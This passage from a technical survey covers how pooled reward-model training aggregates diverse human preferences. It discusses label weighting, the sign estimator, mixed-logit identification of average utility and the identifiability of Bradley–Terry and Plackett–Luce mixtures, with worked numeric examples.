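Type A's weight on the first query is (0.731 − 0.269)/(0.953 − 0.269), or 0.68. Type A needs more weight on the second query because σ flattens its preference more there. Doubling the difference raises type A's choice probability by less than 5 percentage points but lowers type B's by 15. So no fixed weight per person can make both queries fit the average.

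A fixed weight can still produce the right parameter if the errors on different queries cancel. When the two queries are equally common, they cancel at a weight of 0.81 on type A. The weighted choice frequency is then about 83% on both queries, whereas a model of the average predicts 73% on the first and 88% on the second. The second error is half as large but counts twice as much, because the feature difference is twice as large. The fitted parameter is therefore exactly 1, though the fitted model gets both frequencies wrong. If the first query made up 90% of the mix, the same weight would give a parameter of 1.39, and the developer would need a weight of 0.72 instead.

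Fixed weights can also correct the relative importance of several features. Under the Gaussian assumption of Aouad and colleagues, pooled training multiplies each person's preference by their average choice variance, so weighting each person's labels in inverse proportion to that variance cancels the distortion. In the earlier accuracy and brevity example, giving the people who care about brevity 69% of the label weight restores the true ratio of 4. The overall size of the fitted parameter may still be wrong, which matters when a developer weighs reward against drift.

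### Equal weights and the compromise

With equal weights, at most one parameter is exactly recoverable (Proposition 8). If θ fits every query, then θ · x must equal log(p/(1 − p)) on each one, where p is the choice frequency. Any second parameter that fits must give the same values, so it can differ from θ only in directions that no query tests. The same argument works for any other fixed set of label weights.

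At most one parameter value fits all the queries, and in a mixed population usually none does. In the table, the first query requires a value of 0.45 and the second requires 0.12, so no single value fits both.

Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that, with equal weights, pooled training yields the same single parameter whichever queries the developer chooses. This holds when an exact fit exists. Otherwise, training returns the closest available fit, which depends on how often each query appears.

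| Share of labels on the one-unit query | Fitted value of a unit of detail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0.12 |

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which studies a different cause of misfit, gives a formula for this compromise when preferences are weak. The best fit is then approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds of the choice frequencies, with each query weighted by its share of the sample. For a single feature, this means

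θ ≈ (average of x · log-odds) / (average of x²).

The formula reproduces every entry in the table to two decimal places. The two-unit query dominates an equal mix because the formula squares the feature difference, which gives that query four times the influence of a one-unit query.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this dependence is unavoidable when each response has its own reward. If the best single-chooser model gives the wrong win rate for even one pair of responses, some other sampling distribution over the same responses produces different rewards. The proof relies on the best fit reproducing each response's average win rate. Suppose the fit gives the wrong win rate for y against y′. If we sample y′ more often and all other responses proportionally less, the old fit no longer gives y the correct average win rate, so it can't be the best fit to the new sample.

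In the detail example, every mix of queries gives a fit between 0.12 and 0.45, well below the true average of 1. Changing which queries people label is therefore no substitute for reweighting each person's labels.

### What a perfect fit shows

Proposition 9 covers the case in which pooled training reproduces every choice frequency exactly. If every query appears in training, the fitted parameter must be individually mix-recoverable, because the shares of labels that people contributed serve as the required weights. On every query, the model's reward gap then lies between the smallest and largest gaps in the population, but it need not be near the average. A model trained only on the one-unit query fits that query perfectly with 0.45.

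The requirement that every query appears in training is important. Suppose that in both queries the more detailed response also contains a bulleted list, and nobody cares about lists. The model now has two values to fit, d for a unit of detail and b for a list, and it can match both frequencies exactly by solving

d + b = 0.45 and 2d + b = 0.23.

The solution is d = −0.22 and b = 0.67. The model penalizes detail and rewards lists, although people value detail at +1 on average and are all indifferent to lists. On a new query where the responses differ only by a list, it predicts that 66% of people will choose the one with the list, when the true figure is 50%. Including that query in training would have exposed the problem, because the model could no longer have fit the data perfectly.

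A perfect fit can also result from the way a developer built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a perfect fit exists whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent, as when a developer takes all the winners from one generator and all the losers from another. The fitted reward for a response is then the log of the ratio of the two generators' probabilities of producing it. This reward describes the generators and depends on people's utilities only through the choice of which generator to call good.

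### The right weights depend on the answer

We needed the types' utility differences, +3 and −1, to calculate the weight of 0.68. A developer who knows these differences can average them directly and doesn't need weights. So although Proposition 7 shows that suitable weights exist, it gives no way to find them from the labels.

A developer who already knows the average utility difference can reweight the labels without identities. Counting every label for the first response 1.73 times raises the log-odds on the one-unit query from 0.45 to the average of 1, and a multiplier of 5.8 likewise matches the average on the two-unit query. The labels alone don't determine the multiplier, because they would look the same if everyone had a utility difference of 0.45 on the one-unit query, and the right multiplier would then be 1. Identities help with a separate task, estimating each person's utilities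 from repeated choices.

Those estimates are sensitive to small errors for the people who matter most. If a developer mistakes type A's 95.3% on the one-unit query for 99.8%, the estimated average rises from 1 to 2.5, and telling the two percentages apart reliably takes about a hundred answers per person. Labellers could also exploit the correction by answering a little more consistently than their real preferences warrant, which would greatly increase their influence. Ordinary pooled training limits that gain because σ flattens.

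One way to avoid this circularity is to use information from outside the labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) learns the weights from a small set of comparisons that the developer trusts. The method trains a reward model on the large dataset, calculates how a small change in each example's weight would affect the finished model's loss on the trusted set, adjusts the weights and repeats. With 155,577 votes from the Arena leaderboard as training data and 6,796 trusted comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, the weights reduced the loss on unseen comparisons of the same kind as the trusted ones from 0.663 to 0.557. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693.

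The method can also learn a rule that computes a weight from the text of the prompt and the two responses, without any information about who voted. A rule learned on about 45,000 votes still helped when the team applied it to the full dataset and to larger models.

This works well where some labels are more correct than others. The trusted comparisons came from qualified annotators or from checks against a known answer. When people want different things, a trusted set of comparisons is another set of pooled choices, so weights that minimise the loss on it bring the model closer to that group's choice frequencies, not to its average utility. The researchers also tried using the Arena leaderboard's ranking of chatbots as a target, but that ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled votes. In principle, the method accepts any target that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so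 a developer could use direct measurements of utility from a small sample of people. The sample would then need to represent everyone else.

### The effect of counting one source slightly more

A developer who can't find the ideal weights could try to improve the existing ones in small steps. The standard tool is the influence function, which measures how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) uses it to find biased labels. The researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 to favour longer responses, then looked for labels that increased the loss on a validation set of concise, helpful answers. Their method found the flipped labels more accurately than GPT-4o did. The results depend on the validation set, which reflects the developer's view that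 concise answers are better.

Wojtowicz and colleagues replace the validation loss with average welfare. They define a source as one person's labels on one query and calculate how welfare changes when a little weight moves to that source from all the others. The effect is

(σ(β · x) − σ(θ · x)) · (x · η).

The first factor is how much more often this person chooses the first response than the trained model does. The second is how much average welfare would rise if training pushed the model towards the first response on this query. The list η is the same for every source and depends on the average preference, the current model and the queries that appear in training and deployment.

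Their Theorem 5 compares two conditions on these effects:

- **After pooled training, the effects average zero across sources.** This follows from the condition on the best fit, which makes the average of (σ(β · x) − σ(θ · x)) · x zero. Multiplying by η, which is constant, leaves it at zero.
- **If the weights maximise welfare, the effect is zero for every source in use.** Otherwise the developer could raise welfare by moving weight from a source with a lower effect to one with a higher effect.

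On the one-unit query with equal weights, η is 1 and the model chooses the first response 61% of the time. The effect is 0.953 − 0.611, or +0.34, for type A and −0.34 for type B. The two effects cancel, as the first condition requires. But the second condition fails, and moving weight to type A raises welfare.

The average gain keeps rising as type A gets more weight, even beyond 0.68, the weight that recovers the average preference. At 0.68, the model gives the first response 73% of the time, for an average gain of 0.23 over choosing at random. If type A has all the weight, the model gives it 95% of the time and the gain is 0.45. The theorem is about the welfare that a deployed model delivers. A model that samples its responses does better here if its reward exaggerates the average preference, because the best policy is always to give the first response. If the developer deploys a model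 that always picks the response with the higher reward, any weight above 0.34 on type A is enough to make it always give the first response.

The second condition is also necessary but not sufficient for the best weights. Giving type B all the weight would make the effect zero for the only source in use, but the model would then give the worse response 73% of the time.

Taking small steps doesn't avoid the circularity either, because η depends on the average preference. In the mirror-image populations described earlier, whose labels split evenly, giving slightly more weight to labels for the first response raises welfare in one population and lowers it in the other.

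### Weights for groups

Developers seldom know individuals' utilities, but they may know people's age, religion or education. Pollsters have long weighted responses by group when a sample doesn't match the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply a version of this method to 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, which records demographic details. They use a procedure for selecting citizens' assemblies, which draws panels at random subject to quotas, here for seven attributes of the American adult population. Each comparison is weighted by the person's probability of being on a panel of 145, divided by the number of comparisons they gave, so that prolific labellers don't count for more.

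An AI judge then compared the resulting models' answers using 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped write. It chose the weighted model's answers over an unweighted model's 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Some of this small gain may come from evening out the number of comparisons per person, which was not done for the unweighted model.

A model trained only on one randomly drawn panel did better than the weighted model, beating the unweighted model 61.8% of the time. Sana and colleagues prove that the two models' training objectives are the same when averaged over all possible panels, so representativeness alone can't explain the difference. The extra gain must come from the particular panel they drew or from how training behaves on a smaller dataset.

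Group weights can correct a mismatch between labellers and the population. Suppose types A and B are equally common, but type A supplies only 20% of the labels on the one-unit query. The first response then gets 41% of the labels, and the model scores the second higher. Giving each type half the weight brings the frequency back to 61% and the reward gap to 0.45, so the model correctly scores the first response higher. The gap is still less than half the true average of 1, because making the sample representative does not correct for the flattening of σ.

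Giving each person one fixed weight may also leave individual queries unbalanced. If low-income students label few questions about paying for college, a weight high enough to give them sufficient influence on that topic gives them too much on others. Correcting this requires separate weights for each topic and at least some labels from every group on each topic.

A developer could also try to recover the average itself with group weights, by treating each group as one person in Proposition 7. How well this works depends on how closely the groups match people's preferences. The table shows the weight group 1 would need for the fit to equal the true average when two equally large groups contain different shares of type A.

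| Type A's share of group 1 and group 2 | Weight on group 1, one-unit query | Weight on group 1, two-unit query |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.79 | impossible |
| 50% and 50% | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, both groups choose the first response 61% of the time, so every weighting gives the same 61%. In the third row, even giving group 1 all the weight on the two-unit query produces a frequency of only 82%, short of the 88% needed.

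Real demographic groups may often resemble the lower rows. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that group identity does not uniformly predict individuals' labels and that its effect depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests that in some datasets individual preferences may account for more of the variation than demographic groups. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

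Developers might prefer to define groups by what people want. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) groups people by their favourite response and shows that choice frequencies only narrow down how large each group could be. If people choose without noise, everyone whose favourite is a given response chooses it over every alternative, so their share of the population can't exceed that response's lowest choice frequency across comparisons. When three responses tie in every comparison, each could be the favourite of anywhere from none to half of the population.

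## Assumptions under which frequencies reveal the average

A developer can't find the right label weights without knowing or assuming something about people's preferences. If people's utilities lie symmetrically around the average, the majority on each query favours the response with the higher average utility. If utilities are instead linear in features that vary continuously, the developer can learn the average utility from comparisons between very similar responses.

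### Symmetric disagreement

A person's utility difference on a query is t + e, where t is the population's average and e is the person's departure from it. Symmetry means that departures of e and −e are equally common. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under symmetry, the first response gets more than half the labels if and only if t is positive (Proposition 2).

The choice frequency is g(t), the average over people of σ(t + e).

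1. Suppose t = 0, and pair each person who departs by e with one who departs by −e. Their choice probabilities, σ(e) and σ(−e), add up to 1, so g(0) = 1/2.
2. Raising t raises everyone's choice probability, so g is increasing.
3. Therefore g(t) is above 1/2 when t is positive and below 1/2 when t is negative.

The only properties of σ that the proof uses are that it increases and treats the two responses alike. Noise levels can differ between people, as long as people who depart from the average in opposite directions are equally noisy.

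The +3/−1 population is symmetric because its two equally common types are 2 above and 2 below its average of +1. Its 61% majority favours the better response, as the proposition requires. The 65/35 population is not symmetric, because 65% of people are 3 above its average of about −0.5 and 35% are 5.5 below it. Its 60% majority favours the worse response.

When utility differences are distributed asymmetrically, the majority can prefer the option with the lower average utility, but only when the average difference is close enough to zero. If we add the same amount to everyone's utility difference in the 65/35 population, this happens only while the average is between about −1.8 and 0.

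Symmetry is still a strong assumption, because it excludes conflicts between the majority's preference and average utility, and those conflicts are what make average utility worth measuring. In a symmetric population the average equals the median, so at least half of people prefer the response with the higher average utility. This rules out the Pell Grant example, in which many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. Aouad and colleagues call the assumption mild and point out that economists' standard model of varied preferences, the Gaussian mixed logit, satisfies it, but that model's popularity is weak evidence that people's utilities are symmetric.

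Their general statement of the assumption also needs a small correction. It requires people's utilities for each response to be symmetric, but the proof needs symmetric utility differences. This population meets the first condition and not the second:

| Share of population | Utility of response 1 | Utility of response 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| One third | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
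| One third | 3.5 | −3 | +6.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Response 1 has the higher average but gets only 38% of the labels. The version for linear utilities avoids this problem by requiring symmetry of people's whole lists of feature weights.

### The sign estimator

If every query had many labels, a developer could read off each majority. Most datasets have only a few per query, so the developer has to combine evidence across queries. Aouad and colleagues do this with the sign estimator, which fits the reward model that matches as many labels as possible. It replaces cross-entropy with classification loss, which gives the same penalty to every label the model gets wrong, however large the reward gap.

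If a share p of people chooses the first response and the reward gap is d, the average loss on the query is

−(2p − 1) · sign(d).

When p is above 1/2, every positive gap minimises the loss, and a negative gap gives a loss that is 2 · (2p − 1) higher. Under symmetry, the response the majority prefers has the higher average utility on every query, so the average utilities minimise the loss. Any other reward model that minimises it must rank the responses in the same order on the queries in the dataset.

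Cross-entropy lacks this property even in symmetric populations. In the earlier example, two equally common types value three responses at 6, 1, 4 and 3, 9, 4. Response 2 has the highest average utility, but pooled training with equal sampling ranks response 1 first. A population of two equally common types is always symmetric, and here the majority on each of the three pairs agrees with the averages, so the sign estimator finds the right order however often each pair appears. However, response 2 wins only 50.2% of its comparisons with response 1, and distinguishing that from a tie takes more than 200,000 labels on that pair.

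Aouad and colleagues give a similar example with features. Suppose half the population values accuracy at 2 and brevity at −1, and the other half values them at 0 and 1, so the averages are 1 and 0. If the features are independent and Gaussian with the same spread, pooled training still gives brevity 23% as much weight as accuracy, because the half with weaker preferences has more influence on the result. The sign estimator gives brevity no weight.

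If the population isn't symmetric, the sign estimator still follows the majorities. When each response has its own reward and all pairs are sampled equally, it picks the ranking that minimizes the total margin of the majorities it overrules. This is Kemeny's rule from voting theory. A developer who uses the sign estimator on an asymmetric population has therefore replaced Borda count with another voting rule, and both rules pick the worse response in the 65/35 population.

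### A direction without a magnitude

Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change any signs, so the sign estimator can't determine how large the average utility differences are. For linear utilities, it recovers the direction of the average weight list, meaning the relative importance of the features. This requires feature differences that vary continuously and include small differences in every direction. With only a few distinct queries, many directions would fit the majorities equally well.

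A developer can make up for the missing scale by adjusting the penalty for drift. But without linear utilities, the estimator recovers only the order of the responses, which isn't enough to determine the best policy when there is a penalty.

Symmetry does give a lower limit on the average's magnitude. Spreading people out around a positive average lowers the choice frequency p, so the average must be at least log(p/(1 − p)). For a frequency of 61%, that limit is 0.45. There is no upper limit. For example, if half the population has a utility difference of +20 and half has −1.26, the frequency is still 61% but the average is 9.4.

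Aouad and colleagues prove that, with n labels, the angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

1. The estimate then gives the wrong order on a share of queries proportional to α.
2. The average utility difference on those queries is close to zero, so the majority margins are also roughly proportional to α. The expected loss is therefore only about α² above its minimum.
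3. Chance variation in the labels matters only on the queries where the two directions disagree, and it shifts the measured loss by about √(α/n).
4. The labels can reveal the error only if α² is larger than √(α/n), which means that α must be larger than about n^(−1/3).

Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. The theorem also assumes that, in every direction, some people are close to the average. Nobody in the +3/−1 population is close to the average, so the guaranteed rate doesn't apply to that population, although Proposition 2 does.

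Classification loss jumps whenever a reward gap changes sign, which makes it hard to minimise exactly. The researchers therefore replace sign(d) with the smooth curve 2σ(λd) − 1 and raise λ from 1 to at most 15 during training, so that the curve approaches a step.

### An experiment with simulated people

Aouad and colleagues compared the sign estimator with pooled training on a simulated population whose average utilities they knew. They took 200 personas from a collection of about 2,500 "digital twins", each based on one real person's answers to about 500 questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's answers and recorded its probability of choosing each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear utility function with 2,880 features to each persona's probabilities, treated the fitted utilities as the truth and drew simulated labels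 from them.

The next table shows the results, including tests in which the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas. Disagreement is the share of pairs on which the estimate and the true average favour different responses.

| Variance of preferences | Angular error, pooled training | Angular error, sign estimator | Disagreement, pooled training | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
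| As fitted | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times larger | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times larger | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times larger | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

An error of 41° is still large, since a direction unrelated to the true one would be off by about 90°. If feature differences pointed equally often in every direction, a 41° error would produce disagreement on 23% of pairs. The actual disagreement is 8%, so much of the error must be in features that vary little between the responses.

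The researchers also tried an expectation–maximisation (EM) method that uses linked labels. It sorts people into groups, fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group, moves each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats. The final estimate averages the groups' models, weighted by group size. With two groups, this method did better than pooled training. It did worse with three or five groups than with two, and the sign estimator beat all three versions.

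Each simulated labeller gave only five labels, far fewer than a typical annotator in the Community Alignment dataset and too few to assign people to groups reliably. The simulation therefore doesn't show that knowing who gave which label is of little use.

Simulated personas let researchers check an estimate against a known average, which ordinary preference data don't provide. In the experiment, the sign estimator improved on pooled training even though symmetry didn't hold exactly for these personas. But GPT-4o-mini generated the pattern of disagreement, so the experiment can't establish whether symmetry holds closely enough among real people. Between random pairs of personas on random prompts, choice probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Earlier research found that language models could predict the real people's answers to unseen survey questions with about 88%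 accuracy, but those questions weren't comparisons of chatbot responses.

The probabilities are also a doubtful measure of how strongly people care. If GPT-4o-mini gives each response a 50% chance, the persona may be indifferent, or the summary may say too little to predict a strong preference. The fitted utilities treat both cases as indifference. The simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with equal noise for everyone, so the experiment doesn't test those assumptions.

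In a later version of the paper, Aouad and colleagues test the sign estimator on real human feedback and report that it predicts preferences more accurately than the standard method. But a method can predict choices accurately and still fail to identify the better response, as the 65/35 population shows.

### Comparing very similar responses

A developer can avoid assuming symmetry if the queries vary enough. Economists use the random-coefficients logit model, or mixed logit, for a population in which everyone has linear utilities and logistic noise but different feature weights. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2011) proves that in the multinomial version, where people choose among several options, choice frequencies determine the full distribution of weights even if the features vary only within a small range.

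Comparisons of two responses reveal less, but they are enough to determine the average. Suppose the responses differ by an amount x of one feature, which each person values at β per unit. The choice frequency is the average of σ(βx). When x is close to zero, everyone's utility difference falls on the nearly straight part of σ, where the slope is 1/4. Therefore

choice frequency ≈ 1/2 + x · (average of β)/4.

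The average of β is four times the slope of the choice frequency at x = 0. With several features, the developer can vary each one in turn.

The next table applies this to three populations, using their earlier utility differences as the value of one unit of the feature.

| Difference between the responses | Choice frequency, everyone +0.41 | Choice frequency, 65/35 population | Choice frequency, +3/−1 population |
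|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| 0.5 units | 55.1% | 52.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 units | 52.6% | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| 0.1 units | 51.0% | 48.9% | 52.5% |
| Average value of a unit | +0.41 | −0.49 | +1 |

The first two populations look the same at one unit, but at 0.1 units their majorities favour different responses. At that scale, the minority's strong objection is small enough for σ to reflect most of it. If we multiply each frequency's difference from 50% by four and divide by 0.1, we get about +0.41, −0.44 and +0.99, all close to the true averages.

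This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which covers cases where a person's utilities for different responses can be unrelated. Under linear utilities, someone who values one unit at −6 must value a tenth of a unit at −0.6, so each person's reaction to a small difference shows how they would react to a large one.

That inference fails if people react to thresholds. Suppose low-income students don't care whether a chatbot writes slightly more or less about the Pell Grant, but lose a great deal if it never mentions the grant. Comparisons between answers that all mention it wouldn't reveal this loss. Treating the mention as a separate feature doesn't help, because an answer either mentions the grant or doesn't, so the feature can't vary by small amounts.

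The method also assumes a known noise level, since the slope reveals only the average of each person's β divided by their noise level.

Small differences also require many labels. Distinguishing the 65/35 population's 48.9% from a tie takes about 8,000 labels, and measuring the average value to within 0.1 takes about 150,000 labels at a difference of 0.1 units. If the minority valued a unit at −60 instead of −6, the developer would need differences a tenth as large and a hundred times as many labels to measure the average with the same precision. Without a limit on how strong preferences can be, the developer can't know in advance which differences are small enough.

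### Estimating the whole distribution

A developer may also want to know how preferences vary, for example to find out how many people a response would harm. Comparisons of two responses can't fully reveal this, even with linear utilities and unlimited labels. An even split between opposite preferences produces the same label frequencies on every query as universal indifference does.

*Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2013) studies a more general model that doesn't assume logistic noise, and the same problem arises. Two people with exactly opposite weights choose differently on every query, so together they always contribute one choice for each response, whatever their weights. To identify the distribution of weights, Gautier and Kitamura assume that the population contains no such opposites. In a study of shopping, this holds if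 everyone prefers lower prices. It's less clear which feature of a chatbot's responses everyone would want more of.

Estimation is slow even with that assumption. Under favourable conditions, the error of their method shrinks at the rate

N^(−s/(2s + 2d − 1)),

where N is the number of choices, d is the number of weights per person and s measures how smooth the distribution is. With s = 2 and three weights, halving the error takes about 23 times as many choices. With ten weights, it takes about 2,900 times as many. Very different distributions can produce almost the same frequencies, and adding weights makes them harder to tell apart.

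Gautier and Le Pennec (2011), in *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model*, prove that no method can improve substantially on that rate for every distribution of a given smoothness. They also simulated a population with two clusters of preferences and three weights per person. They measured error as the total absolute difference between the estimated and true densities, which ranges from 0 for a perfect estimate to 2 for densities that don't overlap. The error averaged 0.92 with 1,000 choices and 0.34 with 10,000.

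Even if we assume logistic noise, some parts of the distribution are hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that, in the mixed logit model, the share of people whose weight falls below a given value, such as the share who dislike a feature, is only irregularly identified, so no well-behaved estimator of it reaches the usual n^(−1/2) rate. The sign estimator can converge faster because it doesn't estimate the distribution, but it needs symmetry to find the average.

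### Can frequencies test symmetry?

A single choice frequency can't rule out symmetry, because a population in which everyone has the same utility difference is symmetric and can produce any frequency strictly between 0 and 1. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) makes the related point about economic experiments that, if preferences and noise are symmetric and independent of each other, the possible results are the same as if everyone shared the average preference and had symmetric noise.

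Several queries about the same responses can refute symmetry. In a symmetric population, majorities follow the average utilities, and averages can't form a cycle. If majorities favour response 1 over response 2, response 2 over response 3 and response 3 over response 1, then either the population isn't symmetric or the choice model is wrong. The absence of a cycle doesn't confirm symmetry. The earlier three-response population has no cycle, because every choice frequency is 50%, but response 1 has twice the average utility of the others.

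When utilities are linear, shrinking the difference between two responses can't change the sign of the average utility difference, so in a symmetric population it can't change which response the majority favours. This gives a stronger test of symmetry. The 65/35 population fails it, because the first response's share falls from 60% when the responses differ by one unit to 49% when they differ by 0.1 units.

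However, a developer who can run this test doesn't need to assume symmetry, because they can identify the average directly from the same comparisons. Some asymmetric populations also pass the test, but their asymmetry doesn't make the identified average wrong. For example, suppose a quarter of people value a feature at +3, half at +1 and a quarter at −1. This symmetric population produces the same frequency on every query as an asymmetric one with a quarter at +3, a quarter at +1 and half at 0. Both populations have the same slope at zero, so they must have the same average, which is 1.

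Without linear utilities, asymmetry that choice frequencies can't rule out can reverse the order of the averages. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, avoid the assumption by having each person compare the same two responses several times, which provides evidence about that person's own choice probability.

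## Recovering types: pairwise choices against longer rankings

A developer who knew the types in a population could train a separate model for each type or count the people a response would harm, as well as maximise average utility. This requires every type's utilities and its share of the population, which is much more information than one average per query. But assuming that there are only a few types rules out most of the populations that made the average unrecoverable, so anonymous labels are sometimes enough to recover the types.

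### What counts as recovering a mixture

A finite mixture is a population with a fixed number K of types. Each type has a share of the population and its own utilities, and a query's choice frequency is

the sum over types of (share) · σ(that type's utility difference).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

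No data can settle which type to call A and which to call B. Swapping the names, or relabelling, changes nothing about the population, so researchers ignore it and ask for one of two things:

- **Strict identifiability.** No two mixtures of at most K types produce the same data, unless they differ only by relabelling.
- **Generic identifiability.** Exceptions may exist, but they have measure zero. If we drew the shares and utilities at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of hitting an exception would be zero.

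Exceptions typically require an exact coincidence, such as two types with perfectly opposite utilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that one might justifiably assume such cases don't arise in practice. But a population close to an exception produces nearly the same data as a quite different population, so telling them apart may take an enormous number of labels.

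### Two mixtures with identical pairwise frequencies

Their paper includes a simple exception, which we can write as two populations of two equally common types.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, type A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First population, type B | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Second population, type A | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Second population, type B | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In both populations, type B's utilities are the negatives of type A's, so the two types cancel out, leaving every choice frequency at 50% and every response's average utility at zero. But people who like response 1 also like response 2 in the first population and dislike it in the second. A developer who wants one model per type can't tell from pairwise frequencies whether the same model should produce both responses.

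If people instead pick the best of the three, the populations look different. People pick response 3 about 43% of the time in the first population, where type B likes it best, and 12% of the time in the second, where it is nobody's favourite.

### When pairwise comparisons are enough

This example shows that two-type Bradley–Terry mixtures aren't strictly identifiable. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove more generally that pairwise comparisons don't make mixtures of two or more types strictly identifiable, however many responses there are.

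Zhang and colleagues prove that the two-type mixture is nevertheless generically identifiable if there are at least five responses and people compare every pair. With fewer than five responses, there are more unknowns than choice frequencies. Comparing n responses gives n(n − 1)/2 frequencies, while the unknowns are n − 1 utility differences for each type and the share of people who belong to one of the types. Four responses therefore give 6 frequencies for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9.

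Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof has to rule out others.

1. Replace each utility by its exponential. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes a ratio, and multiplying out the denominators leaves a system of polynomial equations.
2. Almost every such system has at least two solutions, namely the true mixture and its relabelled version.
3. A result from algebraic geometry says that if one well-behaved example has exactly two solutions, then almost every system has exactly two.
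4. The researchers used algebra software to check an example. One type, with a share of 30%, had exponentiated utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other had 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. It had exactly two solutions, even counting complex numbers.
5. Further responses can be added one at a time. Once the first five are solved, the comparisons with a sixth reduce to linear equations, which almost always have one solution.

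The theorem covers only two types. By the same count, K types need at least 2K + 1 responses, so seven for three types and nine for four, but the researchers don't determine whether those numbers are enough. They also assume exact frequencies and don't calculate how many labels an analyst would need.

The theorem is also hard to apply to chatbot data because it concerns a single list of responses, whereas a preference dataset has thousands of prompts, each with its own responses. An analyst who solved each prompt separately would find two types every time but wouldn't know how to match the types across prompts. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the analyst can match them by size. But if the shares are equal, relabelling is no longer harmless, because the analyst can't assemble a complete set of preferences for either type.

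### Rankings of three or more responses

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer rankings. A person picks their favourite from all the responses, then their favourite from the rest, and so on. At each step they pick a response with probability

exp(its utility) / (sum of exp(utility) over the responses that remain).

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) compares this to drawing balls from a bag, where a ball with a higher value is more likely to come out early. With two responses, the formula reduces to σ(utility difference).

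A ranking shows several of one person's preferences together, which separate comparisons by different people don't. But even rankings of three responses can't always identify two types. In the following populations, everyone values responses 2 and 3 equally, so only response 1's position in a ranking is informative.

| | Share | Utility of response 1 minus that of the others | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
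|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 70% | +0.29 | 40.0% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| | 30% | +2.08 | 80.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Second population | 20% | −0.69 | 20.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| | 80% | +1.10 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Total in either population | | | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

Everyone in the first population prefers response 1, while a fifth of the second population prefers responses 2 and 3. The average utility difference between response 1 and the other two is 0.83 in the first population and 0.74 in the second. Yet every ranking has the same probability in both populations. Adding more responses that everyone values the same as responses 2 and 3 doesn't help tell the populations apart if people still rank only three at a time.

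This is the smallest case of the proof by Zhao and colleagues. Each row of the table is a list of three numbers, and any four such lists are linearly dependent. The researchers choose the types so that two coefficients are positive and two are negative, which turns the dependence into two mixtures with equal totals. The same argument works for K types ranking m responses whenever m is at most 2K − 1.

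For two types, rankings of four responses are enough in principle to recover the types, but the two populations above produce only slightly different rankings. Response 1 comes first in 43.4% of four-way rankings in the first population and 42.9% in the second, so an analyst who looked only at first places would need about 38,000 rankings to tell the populations apart.

The next table collects the results for a fixed list of responses.

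| Data | Two types | More than two types |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | Generically identifiable with at least five responses | Exceptions exist |
| Best of three | Generically identifiable with at least four responses | Exceptions exist |
| Rankings of four | Strictly identifiable | Exceptions exist |
| Full rankings of m responses | Strictly identifiable if m is at least 4 | Exceptions exist if m is at most 2K − 1; generically identifiable if m is at least 6 and K is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! |

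In the last entry, the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark means factorial. The formula allows two types with six responses, six with eight and 24 with ten. When Zhao and Xia wrote, it was not yet known whether mixtures of three or more types are ever strictly identifiable.

Zhao and Xia prove that two types are also strictly identifiable without full rankings if people pick their favourite from sets of two, three and four responses, because an analyst can reconstruct the necessary ranking probabilities from those picks. The InstructGPT rankings were long enough to identify two types if many people had ranked the same list, but splitting them into pairs discards the information that these theorems use.

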